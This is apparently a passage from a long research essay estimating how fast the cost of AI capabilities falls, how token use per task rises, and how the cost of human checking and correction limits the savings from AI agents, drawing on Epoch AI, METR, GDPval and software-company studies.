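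How fast the price falls depends heavily on the type of problem, even when the method of measurement stays the same. In 2025, Erol and colleagues estimated the frontier cost-of-pass, the lowest expected cost of a correct solution. According to Gundlach and colleagues, these estimates show that it fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, but only 3.2-fold a year on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition.

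### The estimates from 2026

In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. The estimate's author called the 2025 study less than ideal evidence. That study does not account for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and it is unusually vulnerable to developers tuning their models to the benchmarks. In September, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold decline a year. According to Zhu, their estimate covers the cost of completing tasks since 2023 and allows for different reasoning settings and token budgets.

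Zhu's own estimate is far lower, with the price per token at constant quality falling by about 40% a year (a factor of 1.7) between January 2025 and July 2026. The 95% interval is 10% to 59%. His data on the price per completed task don't establish any decline. He wants an index that statistical agencies could use, so he estimates the price of quality across the whole range of models on sale, including many that a cost-conscious user would never pick. Other researchers follow only the cheapest model at each level of ability. This explains only some of the difference, because even the cheapest models in his data fell in price more slowly than the other studies report.

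His index didn't fall between January and July 2026. Half a year is too short to show that the trend has ended, because the index falls in steps when new models enter the market. February and September 2025 alone account for half of its total change.

Studies of the cheapest adequate model are more relevant than Zhu's index for forecasting when a particular problem will become cheap to solve, and studies that count tokens are better. A reasonable central range for the fall in price is therefore 5- to 13-fold a year, with faster declines likely in the first months after a new ability appears. Kording and Marinescu's halving every six months, or fourfold a year, is slightly below that range.

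### What makes the price fall

Gundlach and colleagues separate the causes of the price decline using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. If the price of a given score falls faster among all models than among open-weight ones, the difference is a rough measure of how much competition has reduced profit margins. The rest of the decline comes from technology. They divide this remainder by the fall in the price of computing hardware and attribute what is left to better algorithms. The table gives the yearly factors that follow from their estimates.

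| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Competition | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 | 11.7 |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 70% of the price decline on GPQA, hardware for 21%, and competition for 9%. The corresponding shares on AIME are 48%, 15%, and 37%. The estimated decline due to algorithms is almost the same size on both tests, and competition accounts for nearly all of the difference in total decline.

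These shares are uncertain. The GPQA decline among open-weight models has an interval of 2.2 to 9.6, so the data are compatible with competition having no effect there. The main estimates also include only the best open-weight models for their price. Among all open-weight models, the GPQA decline was just 1.2-fold, less than hardware alone should have produced. A smaller problem is that Gundlach and colleagues assume hardware costs fall 30% a year, which gives a hardware factor of 1.43, but the title of the study they cite refers to a 30% improvement in performance per dollar. That would make the hardware factor 1.3 and the factor for algorithms about 3.5.

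The studies count distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, as part of "algorithms", so they assign no separate share to it. The category also includes better training data and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. Many of these methods reduce the number of active parameters, the numerical values a model uses to produce each token. In an earlier post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues call this number the most important factor in the price of running a model. Models can also learn to reach an answer in fewer steps, as the FrontierMath comparison suggests.

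### Which causes could run out

Competition is the clearest case because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, it can push a price down to the cost of supply but no further. In 2025 they already saw the price decline for all models slowing towards the rate for open-weight ones. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that by mid-2026, open-weight models from Chinese developers offered the best value at the cheap end of an office-work benchmark, while proprietary models such as Gemini and Claude did so at the expensive end. If open-weight prices are close to cost, competition can lower prices only a little further at the cheap end but much more at the expensive end.

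There is also a limit to how efficiently software can use a given chip. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* includes such optimisations among the gains that take a lot of work and always have a ceiling. For example, a program that already keeps a chip busy 80% of the time can run at most 25% faster with better scheduling. But each new chip design needs new optimisation, so similar gains may be available with every generation.

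Distillation may stop working below a certain model size. Epoch AI expects that models with too few parameters can't have strong general abilities as agents, however developers train them. Nobody knows where that limit is, and it probably differs between tasks. A small model might be enough to classify invoices but not to run a month-long software project.

Cheaper hardware contributes much less than better algorithms, but it may be the most dependable cause. Its effect on agents may also be larger than the factor of 1.43. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But more capacity doesn't necessarily lower prices, and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

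### From $1,000 to $10

If the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of f each year, the time t in years for a task's running cost to fall from c₀ to c₁ is:

t = ln(c₀/c₁) / ln(f)

Suppose a professional charges $1,000 for a job, and the first AI able to do it also costs $1,000 to run. The two yardsticks for trivial cost are then $100 and $10.

| Yearly decline | Years to $100 (10%) | Years to $10 (1%) |
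|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (Zhu's index) | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 3-fold (better algorithms alone) | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 13-fold | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 50-fold | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The starting cost has a fairly small effect on how long the price takes to reach $10. If the first AI costs $10,000 rather than $1,000, the wait is only one year longer at a tenfold annual decline. The rate of decline also matters little above about fivefold a year, since going from 5-fold to 50-fold shortens the wait by only 1.7 years. It matters a great deal at lower rates. If competition stopped contributing to the fall in the AIME price, the wait for the $10 price would lengthen from 1.9 years to 3. If only hardware continued to improve, the wait would be almost 13 years.

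The formula treats f as constant, but prices have tended to fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score. The first tenfold reduction may therefore come sooner than the formula gives, and the second later. The formula also covers only the cost of running an attempt, which was already the smallest part of the total in the $600 example.

### Does a cheaper model with the same score do the same work?

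A cheap model can match an older one on one test but fall short on another. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3 Haiku matched GPT-4 in March 2024 on GPQA Diamond, a science test, at $0.50 per million tokens. But on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, Haiku scored only 71% against GPT-4's 86%, and the cheapest model that matched GPT-4 was still GPT-4 Turbo at $15. The price of matching GPT-4 therefore differed 30-fold between the two tests. By the end of the year the gap had narrowed only to 18-fold, with Phi 4 at $0.12 on GPQA Diamond and Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19 on MMLU.

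A user who needs everything GPT-4 could do has to pay at least the higher of the two prices, and possibly more, since the two exams don't test everything it could do. GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA is a weak standard for professional work, because guessing on its four-option questions would score about 25%.

Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the rapid price declines may partly reflect how researchers measure ability. If a small model handles textbook contracts as well as a large one but fails on unusual clauses, a test of textbook contracts will show a large price drop, even though a law firm whose clients need unusual clauses will still need the large model.

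Leaked test questions have a similar effect if models memorise the answers, as Witkin suspects happened with some of METR's tasks. Zhu looked for signs of leaks by checking whether nine older benchmarks behaved differently for models released at different times. Six did, in a way consistent with leaks. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under two of his three statistical treatments it slowed the estimated price decline by enough to turn an annual fall of 50% into one of about 25%. Under the third, the slowdown was smaller and could have been zero.

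The ranking held up because leaks had mostly widened the gaps between models without changing their order. But a price index depends on the size of those gaps, because people use it to work out how much of a price difference pays for extra ability. So Lewis's objection that no scale of AI ability has equal units is a practical problem for anyone who wants to know how fast ability is getting cheaper.

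Leaked test answers probably don't explain most of the decline. WeirdML's problems are unusual enough that models are less likely to have memorised the answers, and the cost of a given score still fell about 64-fold a year. But WeirdML consists of short programming problems, not professional projects, and there is much less evidence about the price of paid work. Of the tests that Gundlach and colleagues used, SWE-bench Verified most resembles paid work, and it gave their least certain estimate. Zhu's dataset includes GDPval scores for only 11 models and Remote Labor Index scores for only 12, which is very little data for tracking the price of work that meets a professional standard.

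### Abilities that no model has yet

All of these series track the prices of abilities that models already have. Epoch's line for a GPQA score of 53% starts in May 2024 with GPT-4o, the first model in the data to reach it. Before then the score had no price, and the falling prices of lower scores did not indicate when a model would reach it. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier, who co-wrote the Epoch study, is fairly confident that a new capability quickly gets cheaper after it first appears at the frontier, but unsure whether prices will keep falling so fast.

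A forecast of when AI will solve a new class of problems cheaply needs two dates, one for when an AI can first solve them and one for when the price has fallen far enough. If the first dependable AI for complex tax disputes arrives in 2028 at $1,000 per case, a tenfold yearly decline brings the running cost to $10 in 2030. If it arrives in 2038 at the same price, the cost reaches $10 in 2040. People can't use price data to settle a disagreement about when an ability will arrive.

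Price and ability affect each other to some extent, because developers have achieved some of the higher scores by spending more on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that GPQA scores improved about half as fast at constant cost as they did overall. Holding cost constant made much less difference on AIME. Cheaper computation could therefore make some abilities available sooner by making longer attempts affordable. But Erol and colleagues found that common techniques for spending more computation on each answer typically raised the cost of a correct solution.

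In the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects to a professional standard, on a budget of $150 each. If the price falls tenfold a year, an agent could do the same projects for $15 each after one year and $1.50 after two. But we can't predict from the price trend alone when an agent could complete the other 84%.

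## What the hardest tasks cost to run

At any given time, the hardest tasks that AI can do are also the most expensive to run. The bill for them has been rising while the price of a token falls, because models use many more tokens per task:

cost per task = tokens used × price per token

Reasoning models generate more tokens before each step, agents take more steps, and users run several attempts in parallel and keep the best one. These increases multiply, so a task can cost more even as the price per token falls. Suppose an older agent generates 1,000 tokens at each of 20 steps, or 20,000 in total. At $10 per million tokens, the task costs 20 cents. A newer agent generates 5,000 tokens at each of 100 steps, and the user runs eight attempts, for a total of 4 million tokens. At $2 per million, the task costs $8, or 40 times as much.

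The example leaves out what the agent reads. At each step, an agent normally reprocesses the whole record of its earlier steps. If each step adds k tokens to that record, an agent that takes n steps reads about kn²/2 tokens. With 2,000 tokens per step, that is 2.5 million tokens for 50 steps and 40 million for 200, so four times as many steps need 16 times as many tokens. The actual bill grows more slowly than this because developers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, and an agent can replace its record with a summary.

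Parallel attempts also bring diminishing returns. If each of eight independent attempts has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 57%. The user pays eight times as much for less than six times the chance of success, and still has to find a correct attempt among the failures.

### The best models cost more to run each year

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, but the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year. They attribute the rise to bigger models and longer reasoning. The questions on a benchmark stay the same each year, so longer tasks can't be the cause.

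The two trends affect different buyers. Suppose two firms each spend $100 on a batch of questions and run the same batch again a year later. The first always uses the best model available and pays $300 the second time, at the low end of the range. The second accepts the same quality of answers as before and pays $10 to $20.

In 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The model's score was a breakthrough at the time, but many people can solve such a puzzle in a few minutes, so o3 cost far more than a human would have.

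### Zhu's price per completed task

If token use per task rises as fast as token prices fall, completed tasks don't get cheaper. Zhu wrote in the first version of his study, dated 1 September 2026, that the buyer's price per completed task had stopped falling. However, he considered only the gap between the per-token and per-task trends established, not the direction of the per-task trend.

His current version withdraws the per-task result. It gives three estimates of how the price of a completed task changes at constant quality, and they don't agree even on the direction. Converted from logarithms to percentages, they are:

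| Method | Months covered | Change per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months in one regression | April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| Seven-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| 13-month windows | March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

The sign changes with the window partly because each method covers different months. A window must fill with data before it yields its first price change, so the longest window leaves the shortest series. Zhu chose the 13-month window in advance, so there is less reason to suspect he picked it for its result, but its yearly rate is estimated from only four months of change.

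The token counts are a bigger problem. Artificial Analysis measured how many tokens each model uses per task only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. About two thirds of his observations therefore combine an old price with a later token count, and the index misses any change in a model's token use after its release. It also includes few of the models that a cost-conscious user would choose, and only 14 of the 87 that Epoch AI used to estimate a 13-fold yearly decline. Zhu therefore says that his per-task figures can't test that estimate. The figures also don't show whether completed work is getting cheaper, because all three intervals include both falls and rises.

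### Ord's hourly cost

A higher cost per task is less worrying if the tasks are larger, since people also charge more for longer jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two possible reasons why computation per task is growing. Models may be using more computation for the same work, or they may be taking on larger tasks that need more. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, thinks most of the recent progress probably doesn't depend on using more computation for the same work, a trend that can continue only until AI becomes too expensive to be useful.

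The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), adjusts for task size by calculating an hourly cost. He divides an agent's cost on a task at its 50% time horizon by the hours a human would need. His data come from a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results, which shows how long a task each agent can complete as spending increases. Human engineers cost about $120 an hour at best, and this rate is roughly the same for short and long tasks. Agents start out much cheaper, but at some point extra spending hardly lengthens the tasks they can complete.

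xAI's Grok 4 costs 40 cents an hour at its cheapest and $13 an hour where its performance begins to level off. For o3, the cost rises from $40 an hour at its cheapest to $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. A 45-minute task therefore costs about $10 and a two-hour task $240, or 24 times as much for a task less than three times as long.

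An attempt by o3 at its full horizon costs $525, while an engineer would charge $180 for the same work. Since o3 succeeds half the time, the expected cost of a success is $1,050, excluding the cost of checking it. Ord warns against relying on such comparisons because METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of the older o1. He suspects the true costs could be several times lower.

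Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He concludes that the best agents may be getting more expensive relative to people, and that practical use will fall further behind METR's trend. His curves clearly show that each agent becomes expensive near its limit, but the evidence that agents' costs are rising relative to people's is weaker. The curves cover only a few models, and Ord didn't plot hourly cost against release date, which he says a better analysis would do. He describes his evidence as moderate.

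Comparisons with human costs are also scarce for the longest tasks. METR (2026) noted in July that most good benchmarks of AI research have no human results, or have human results only for eight or 40 hours of work.

### Epoch's reply

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that every model in Ord's comparison was among the best available when it came out. The comparison therefore shows what an ability costs when it is new, but not how that cost falls afterward. Epoch AI's main example is the drop from 43 million tokens to 5 million for the same FrontierMath score, which cut the cost by about two thirds in eight months. Developers can also train models to be brief, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

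If costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI assumes, even o3's $350 an hour would drop to $12, a tenth of the human rate, within about 18 to 25 months. That is good evidence that high costs won't be permanent. But FrontierMath consists of maths problems with definite answers, and nobody has shown that the cost of long agent projects falls as fast. The cost of an ability also can't start falling until some model has it, so the expected decline doesn't show that the next ability will be affordable when it arrives.

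Each new ability can become cheaper over time, as Epoch AI says, while practical use still falls further behind the frontier, as Ord says. Suppose each year's new abilities start out g times as expensive, relative to a human, as the previous year's, and every ability then gets cheaper by a factor of f a year. The wait until a new ability becomes affordable then grows by ln(g)/ln(f) years for each year of progress. If g is 3 and f is 10, that is 0.48 years, so a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months regardless of cost would double only every 5.3 months at a fixed fraction of the human price.

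If g is 1, the wait stays the same and METR's doubling time needs no correction. Nobody has measured g for agents' hourly costs, but it could be measured by plotting those costs against release date, as Ord proposes. The value of 3 is the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range for frontier models, which describes benchmarks whose tasks don't get longer.

Future values of g depend partly on how developers improve their models. Developers pay for training once and can spread that cost over all their users, but the running cost recurs with every task. In a related essay, Ord argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, and that it is an expensive way to raise scores. He compared two curves for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on AIME problems. Its score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much computation per answer, but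 only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Since the second gain is roughly half the first, matching the first through training would take about 10,000 (100 × 100) times as much reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI accepts that longer outputs account for much of the benefit but gives little weight to the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its chart, the chart had few data points, and better training methods can make the curve much steeper. Progress on AIME and SWE-bench Verified depended less on higher spending than progress on GPQA Diamond did. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be the reason, because it doesn't directly raise the cost of running a model. If they are right, developers can improve models in some fields without making each answer much more expensive.

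### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

In late March 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $14 of computation a day, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, who took the figure from OpenAI's report. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August the median was more than $600 a day, and that researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. In a later post, OpenAI gave October figures of $2,400 for the median and $23,000 for the 90th percentile.

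At METR's rate of $120 an hour, a human engineer costs $960 for an eight-hour day. The median researcher's agents cost about 60% of that in August and two and a half times that in October. OpenAI's researchers probably earn far more than $120 an hour, so the agents would cost less relative to their pay. The agents' cost is also in addition to the researcher's salary, because she still directs them.

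The researchers were using agents much more, so these daily bills could have risen even if each task cost the same. In June, the most active 1% of OpenAI's internal users of Codex, its coding agent, regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day across several agents. By mid-August, the research staff as a whole logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human shift, and a typical researcher ran four agents in parallel, according to Tunguz.

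If an agent-workday is eight hours, 3.14 of them come to about 25 hours, so $600 works out to about $24 per hour of agent time. This figure is rough because it combines a median bill with what looks like an average number of hours. The heaviest users raise the average, so the median researcher probably ran fewer hours and paid more for each. An hour of agent time also differs from an hour of human work. Agents are faster on the tasks they complete, but in October they still failed at more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks when working without help.

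Epoch AI's Erdős problems are a better guide to the cost of a very hard task, because the total can be divided by the number of solutions. These are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of them still open. The work used more than $220,000 of computation and produced five solutions, at over $44,000 each. There is no market price to compare this with, because mathematicians don't quote fees for such problems. At $120 an hour, $44,000 would pay for about nine weeks of a mathematician's time. At that rate, the AI was cheaper only if a mathematician would have needed more than about nine weeks per solution on average, including time spent on problems she failed to solve.

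### List prices and actual costs

OpenAI valued its researchers' use of agents at API prices, which are what outside developers pay. The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that these prices don't show what OpenAI itself pays to run the agents. If running them cost a third of the list price, the median researcher's $2,400 of use in October would have cost the company $800. The work might be worth $800 but not $2,400, so OpenAI's heavy use doesn't prove that agents are worth their list price to anyone else.

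The list price may still be the right measure of what OpenAI gives up. When computing capacity is scarce, the company could have sold every hour that researchers use, so its cost is the lost sale, not just the electricity and the wear on the chips. If the capacity would otherwise sit idle, the cost would be much lower.

Outside customers don't always pay the list price either, because developers offer discounts for repeated text, work that can wait and large contracts. Zhu notes that the public record doesn't show whether these discounts have grown or shrunk. If they have grown, the price customers pay has fallen faster than the list price.

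### Shortages of chips, memory and power

Average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Individual chips have become more expensive. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but it delivers about 200 times the performance, by Epoch AI's estimate. These gains make computation cheaper only if buyers can get enough chips.

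Rising memory prices could interrupt this decline. Memory makes up 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the price of memory doubled, component costs would rise by 63%. If chip prices rose by the same percentage, that would more than cancel a year's improvement in performance per dollar. Chip makers might absorb part of the increase, since Nvidia, which receives most of the spending, has a relatively high profit margin. That margin also leaves room for prices to fall if competitors can supply enough chips.

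Power limits the quantity of computation more than it affects the price. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even with the initial cost spread over ten years, operating expenses, including electricity, are less than a fifth of the annual total. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the cost of computation by less than a fifth. Delay matters more, because a data centre of this size takes about two years to build, and a company without a grid connection can't use its chips, whatever the price of electricity.

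AI companies' demand for chips is growing faster than the supply. Anthropic's spending on computation is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Since each dollar also buys more performance every year, these two companies must be taking a growing share of the world's new computing power. They can do so only by outbidding other buyers or reserving capacity before them.

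Epoch AI expects a shortage soon if these trends continue, especially for agents that keep long records in memory. It thinks the price of frontier abilities would rise for those willing to pay, while everyday users would switch to smaller models. Those users wouldn't necessarily lose any ability, because small models quickly catch up with the previous frontier. The yearly price decline for existing abilities, f, could then stay high while the growth in the starting price of new ones, g, increased.

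Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents that use efficient open models. If each person ran four agents in parallel, as OpenAI's typical researcher did in August, the frontier capacity would serve 8 million to 43 million people at a time, far fewer than the number who work at computers.

Model prices up to the summer of 2026 show no clear sign of a shortage. Zhu reports a median price change of zero among 203 models on sale in both July and August. But developers seldom change a model's price after release, so a shortage would probably appear first in the prices of new models or in tighter usage limits. The pause in his per-token index between January and July 2026 is consistent with a shortage, but it could equally be the gap before the next cheap model.

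## The cost of human checking and correction

When OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025, it claimed that frontier models complete the benchmark's tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than professionals. This compares the professional's hours and wages with the model's computing time and list price, but leaves out the time someone spends reading the result, deciding whether it is good enough and fixing it if it isn't. When Patwardhan and colleagues add the cost of that time in an appendix to the GDPval paper, most of the advantage disappears.

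### GDPval's savings after review

Each of the 220 tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes, worth $361 at the median wages for their occupations. GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, or about four and a half minutes and 76 cents per task. Experts grading a task for the first time took an average of 109 minutes, worth $86. Checking a GPT-5 attempt cost over 100 times as much as producing it.

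Suppose a user makes up to n attempts, checks each one, and does the job herself if they all fail. With the earlier symbols (a for running an attempt, v for checking it, p for the chance that it is good enough, h for the human price), her expected cost is:

(a + v) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p + (1 − p)ⁿ × h

The first part is the cost of the attempts and their checks, and the second is the cost of the human work when every attempt fails. Setting n to 1 gives the cost with human fallback, and letting n grow without limit gives the cost with retries. The table shows how many times cheaper than the professional each model was.

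| Model | Win rate | Computation only | One attempt, then human | Retry until success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o has by far the lowest running cost, yet using it costs more than hiring the professional. At these prices, an attempt is worth checking only if its chance of success is at least 24% ($86 out of $361). GPT-5's speed advantage shrinks in the same way, from 90-fold to 1.12-fold with one attempt and 1.39-fold with retries.

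Newer models improve these figures. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, counting ties as successes. If its computation were free and checking still cost $86, a finished task would cost $141 with human fallback and $101 with retries, or 39% and 28% of the human price. Even if a model never failed, checking would still cost $86 per task, so the cost can't fall by more than a factor of 4.2 while someone spends 109 minutes checking each result.

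The formula probably overstates the cost of correction, because it treats every failed job as one a human must redo from scratch. If repairing GPT-5's failures took half as long as starting over, one attempt plus repairs would cost $197, making the model 1.8 times cheaper instead of 1.18. It's harder to tell whether 109 minutes is too long or too short. Reading the professional's work as well took the graders extra time, but it also gave them a good answer to compare with the model's.

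Skipping the check would save almost all of the $361. But experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. That is nearly 2% of all its work if the rated sample was typical. An average loss of about $20,000 per catastrophe would then cancel the saving, even if every other mistake were harmless.

### A company that doubled its output

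In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and measured their output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product.

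The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this increase would have happened without AI. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI multiplied each adopter's output by about 1.5.

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests to review as before, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%, and the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

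Together, these figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, hardly faster than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer did about as much careful reviewing as before. The number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. According to He and colleagues, the company kept up by routing work around human reviewers, not by reviewing faster.

Quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. If those measures are adequate, much of the old checking was unnecessary, and the company has cut v without raising the number of undetected errors. But they would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet, or code that will be hard to change in two years, so they are better evidence against a sudden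 collapse in quality than against a slow decline.

The company's computing bill is also small compared with the cost of human time. It spent $856 per developer on its main coding tool in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. At the $120 an hour that Ord uses for engineers, $19 would pay for less than ten minutes of review.

Public code shows a similar but less clear drift. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, but people may have read some of these without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Human review was typically about eight percentage points less common for AI-written pull requests than for others. The gap disappeared when the study weighted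 the results by contributor, which suggests a few very prolific people account for it.

### Much more code, slightly more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, with similar developers from a year earlier. Those who adopted every generation of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved bundles of changes) rose by 180%, pull requests by about 150%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

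The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to the human work still needed at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so each is a poor substitute for the other. This corresponds to ρ = −3 in the production formula that Kording and Marinescu use. With equal weights, unlimited free code would then raise output at a stage AI doesn't touch by at most 26% if people put in the same effort there.

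A shortage of human checking could explain these results, but so could other causes. Releases may have grown larger, which a count of releases wouldn't show, or developers may have run out of products worth launching. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but no increase in total use. Faster review wouldn't help if people don't want the extra apps.

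### METR's randomised trials

The most direct way to measure how much time checking and correction take is to time people with and without AI. METR did this with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The recorded time with AI includes prompting, checking and repairs.

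In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). That result, which sceptics still cite, applies to tools that are now well over a year old. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI shortened tasks by 18% among ten developers from the first trial (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% among the 47 new recruits (15% shorter to 9% longer), but neither result rules out zero effect.

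METR (2026) considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

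Leaving out even a few tasks of this kind can greatly change the measured saving. If developers held back a fifth of their tasks, and AI would have cut the time for those by 90%, an 18% saving on the rest would become 32% overall, assuming all tasks are equally long. Time is also harder to record when a developer works on something else while an agent runs. Even so, neither trial shows anything close to the 90% saving across all tasks that the 10% yardstick requires. The tools of late 2026 may save more time, but METR would need a different trial design to find out.

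### Why checking may become the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues base their claim that checking will stay expensive while production gets cheaper on this formula:

cost to verify = w(S) × t/S

S is the checker's experience, w(S) is her wage, and t is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right. That time is milliseconds for a program that won't run and years for an investment. The formula doesn't include computing power, so cheaper chips don't lower the result.

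Hiring more experienced experts may not lower the cost of checking. If their speed rises in proportion to their experience but their pay rises faster, each check costs more. For example, if pay grows with experience to the power of 1.5, someone with four times the experience checks four times as fast but earns eight times the wage, so each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues also expect experts to become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by first doing routine tasks, which AI is taking over.

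The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure any of these quantities. Its treatment of the delay, t, is also debatable. An expert who approves an investment doesn't spend the next five years checking it. The delay affects her risk of being blamed for a mistake more than the hours she works, so it belongs with the cost of undetected errors. And when experts check AI's work, they produce examples that developers could use to train automated checkers, which would lower the cost of checking.

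Their prediction that firms will use unchecked work does match what He and colleagues found. The software company merged its extra code and let the share of code that no human reviewed grow.

### Proofs and legal opinions

The effort of checking work, compared with doing it, varies widely. Proofs that a computer can check require among the least, because a person only has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, which is usually a small part of the work.

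A legal opinion is near the other extreme. A lawyer can't tell whether it omits a decisive case without searching for relevant cases herself, which was most of the original job. If checking takes 80% as long as writing the opinion, then even a perfect AI with free computation saves only 20% of the lawyer's time, and an AI that succeeds less than 80% of the time saves nothing. The figure for checking time is an illustration, since good measurements for legal work are lacking.

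The same profession can include both kinds of task. A tax adviser can check a completed return line by line against the client's records, but checking a plan to restructure the client's business requires considering alternatives that are missing from the plan. Errors of omission are generally expensive to find because nothing on the page shows that something is missing.

### Can AI check AI?

AI can already check its own work for mechanical faults. When Patwardhan and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to inspect its files, the share of runs in which it looked at images of its work rose from 15% to 97%. Stray black squares, which had appeared in over half of its PDFs, disappeared. But the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%, even though the instructions described such errors in detail.

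Judging whether work is good enough is harder. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts almost as often as experts agreed with one another, but an agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader's mistakes are random or biased in one direction. The Remote Labor Index's automated judge was far too lenient. People had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that it accepted. A client who relied on it would pay almost nothing for checking but receive mostly unusable projects.

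Adding AI checkers helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose an AI gets 10% of jobs wrong and each checker catches 90% of the errors. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, one job in 100 is still wrong after one check, and one in 1,000 after two. But if no current model can notice one error in 20, at least one job in 200 will still be wrong however many checkers the user adds. Researchers could measure how many errors different models all miss by planting known errors in professional work and recording which ones each model fails to catch.

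AI code reviews can also create work for people. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. The study found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulties caused by the volume of AI-written code.

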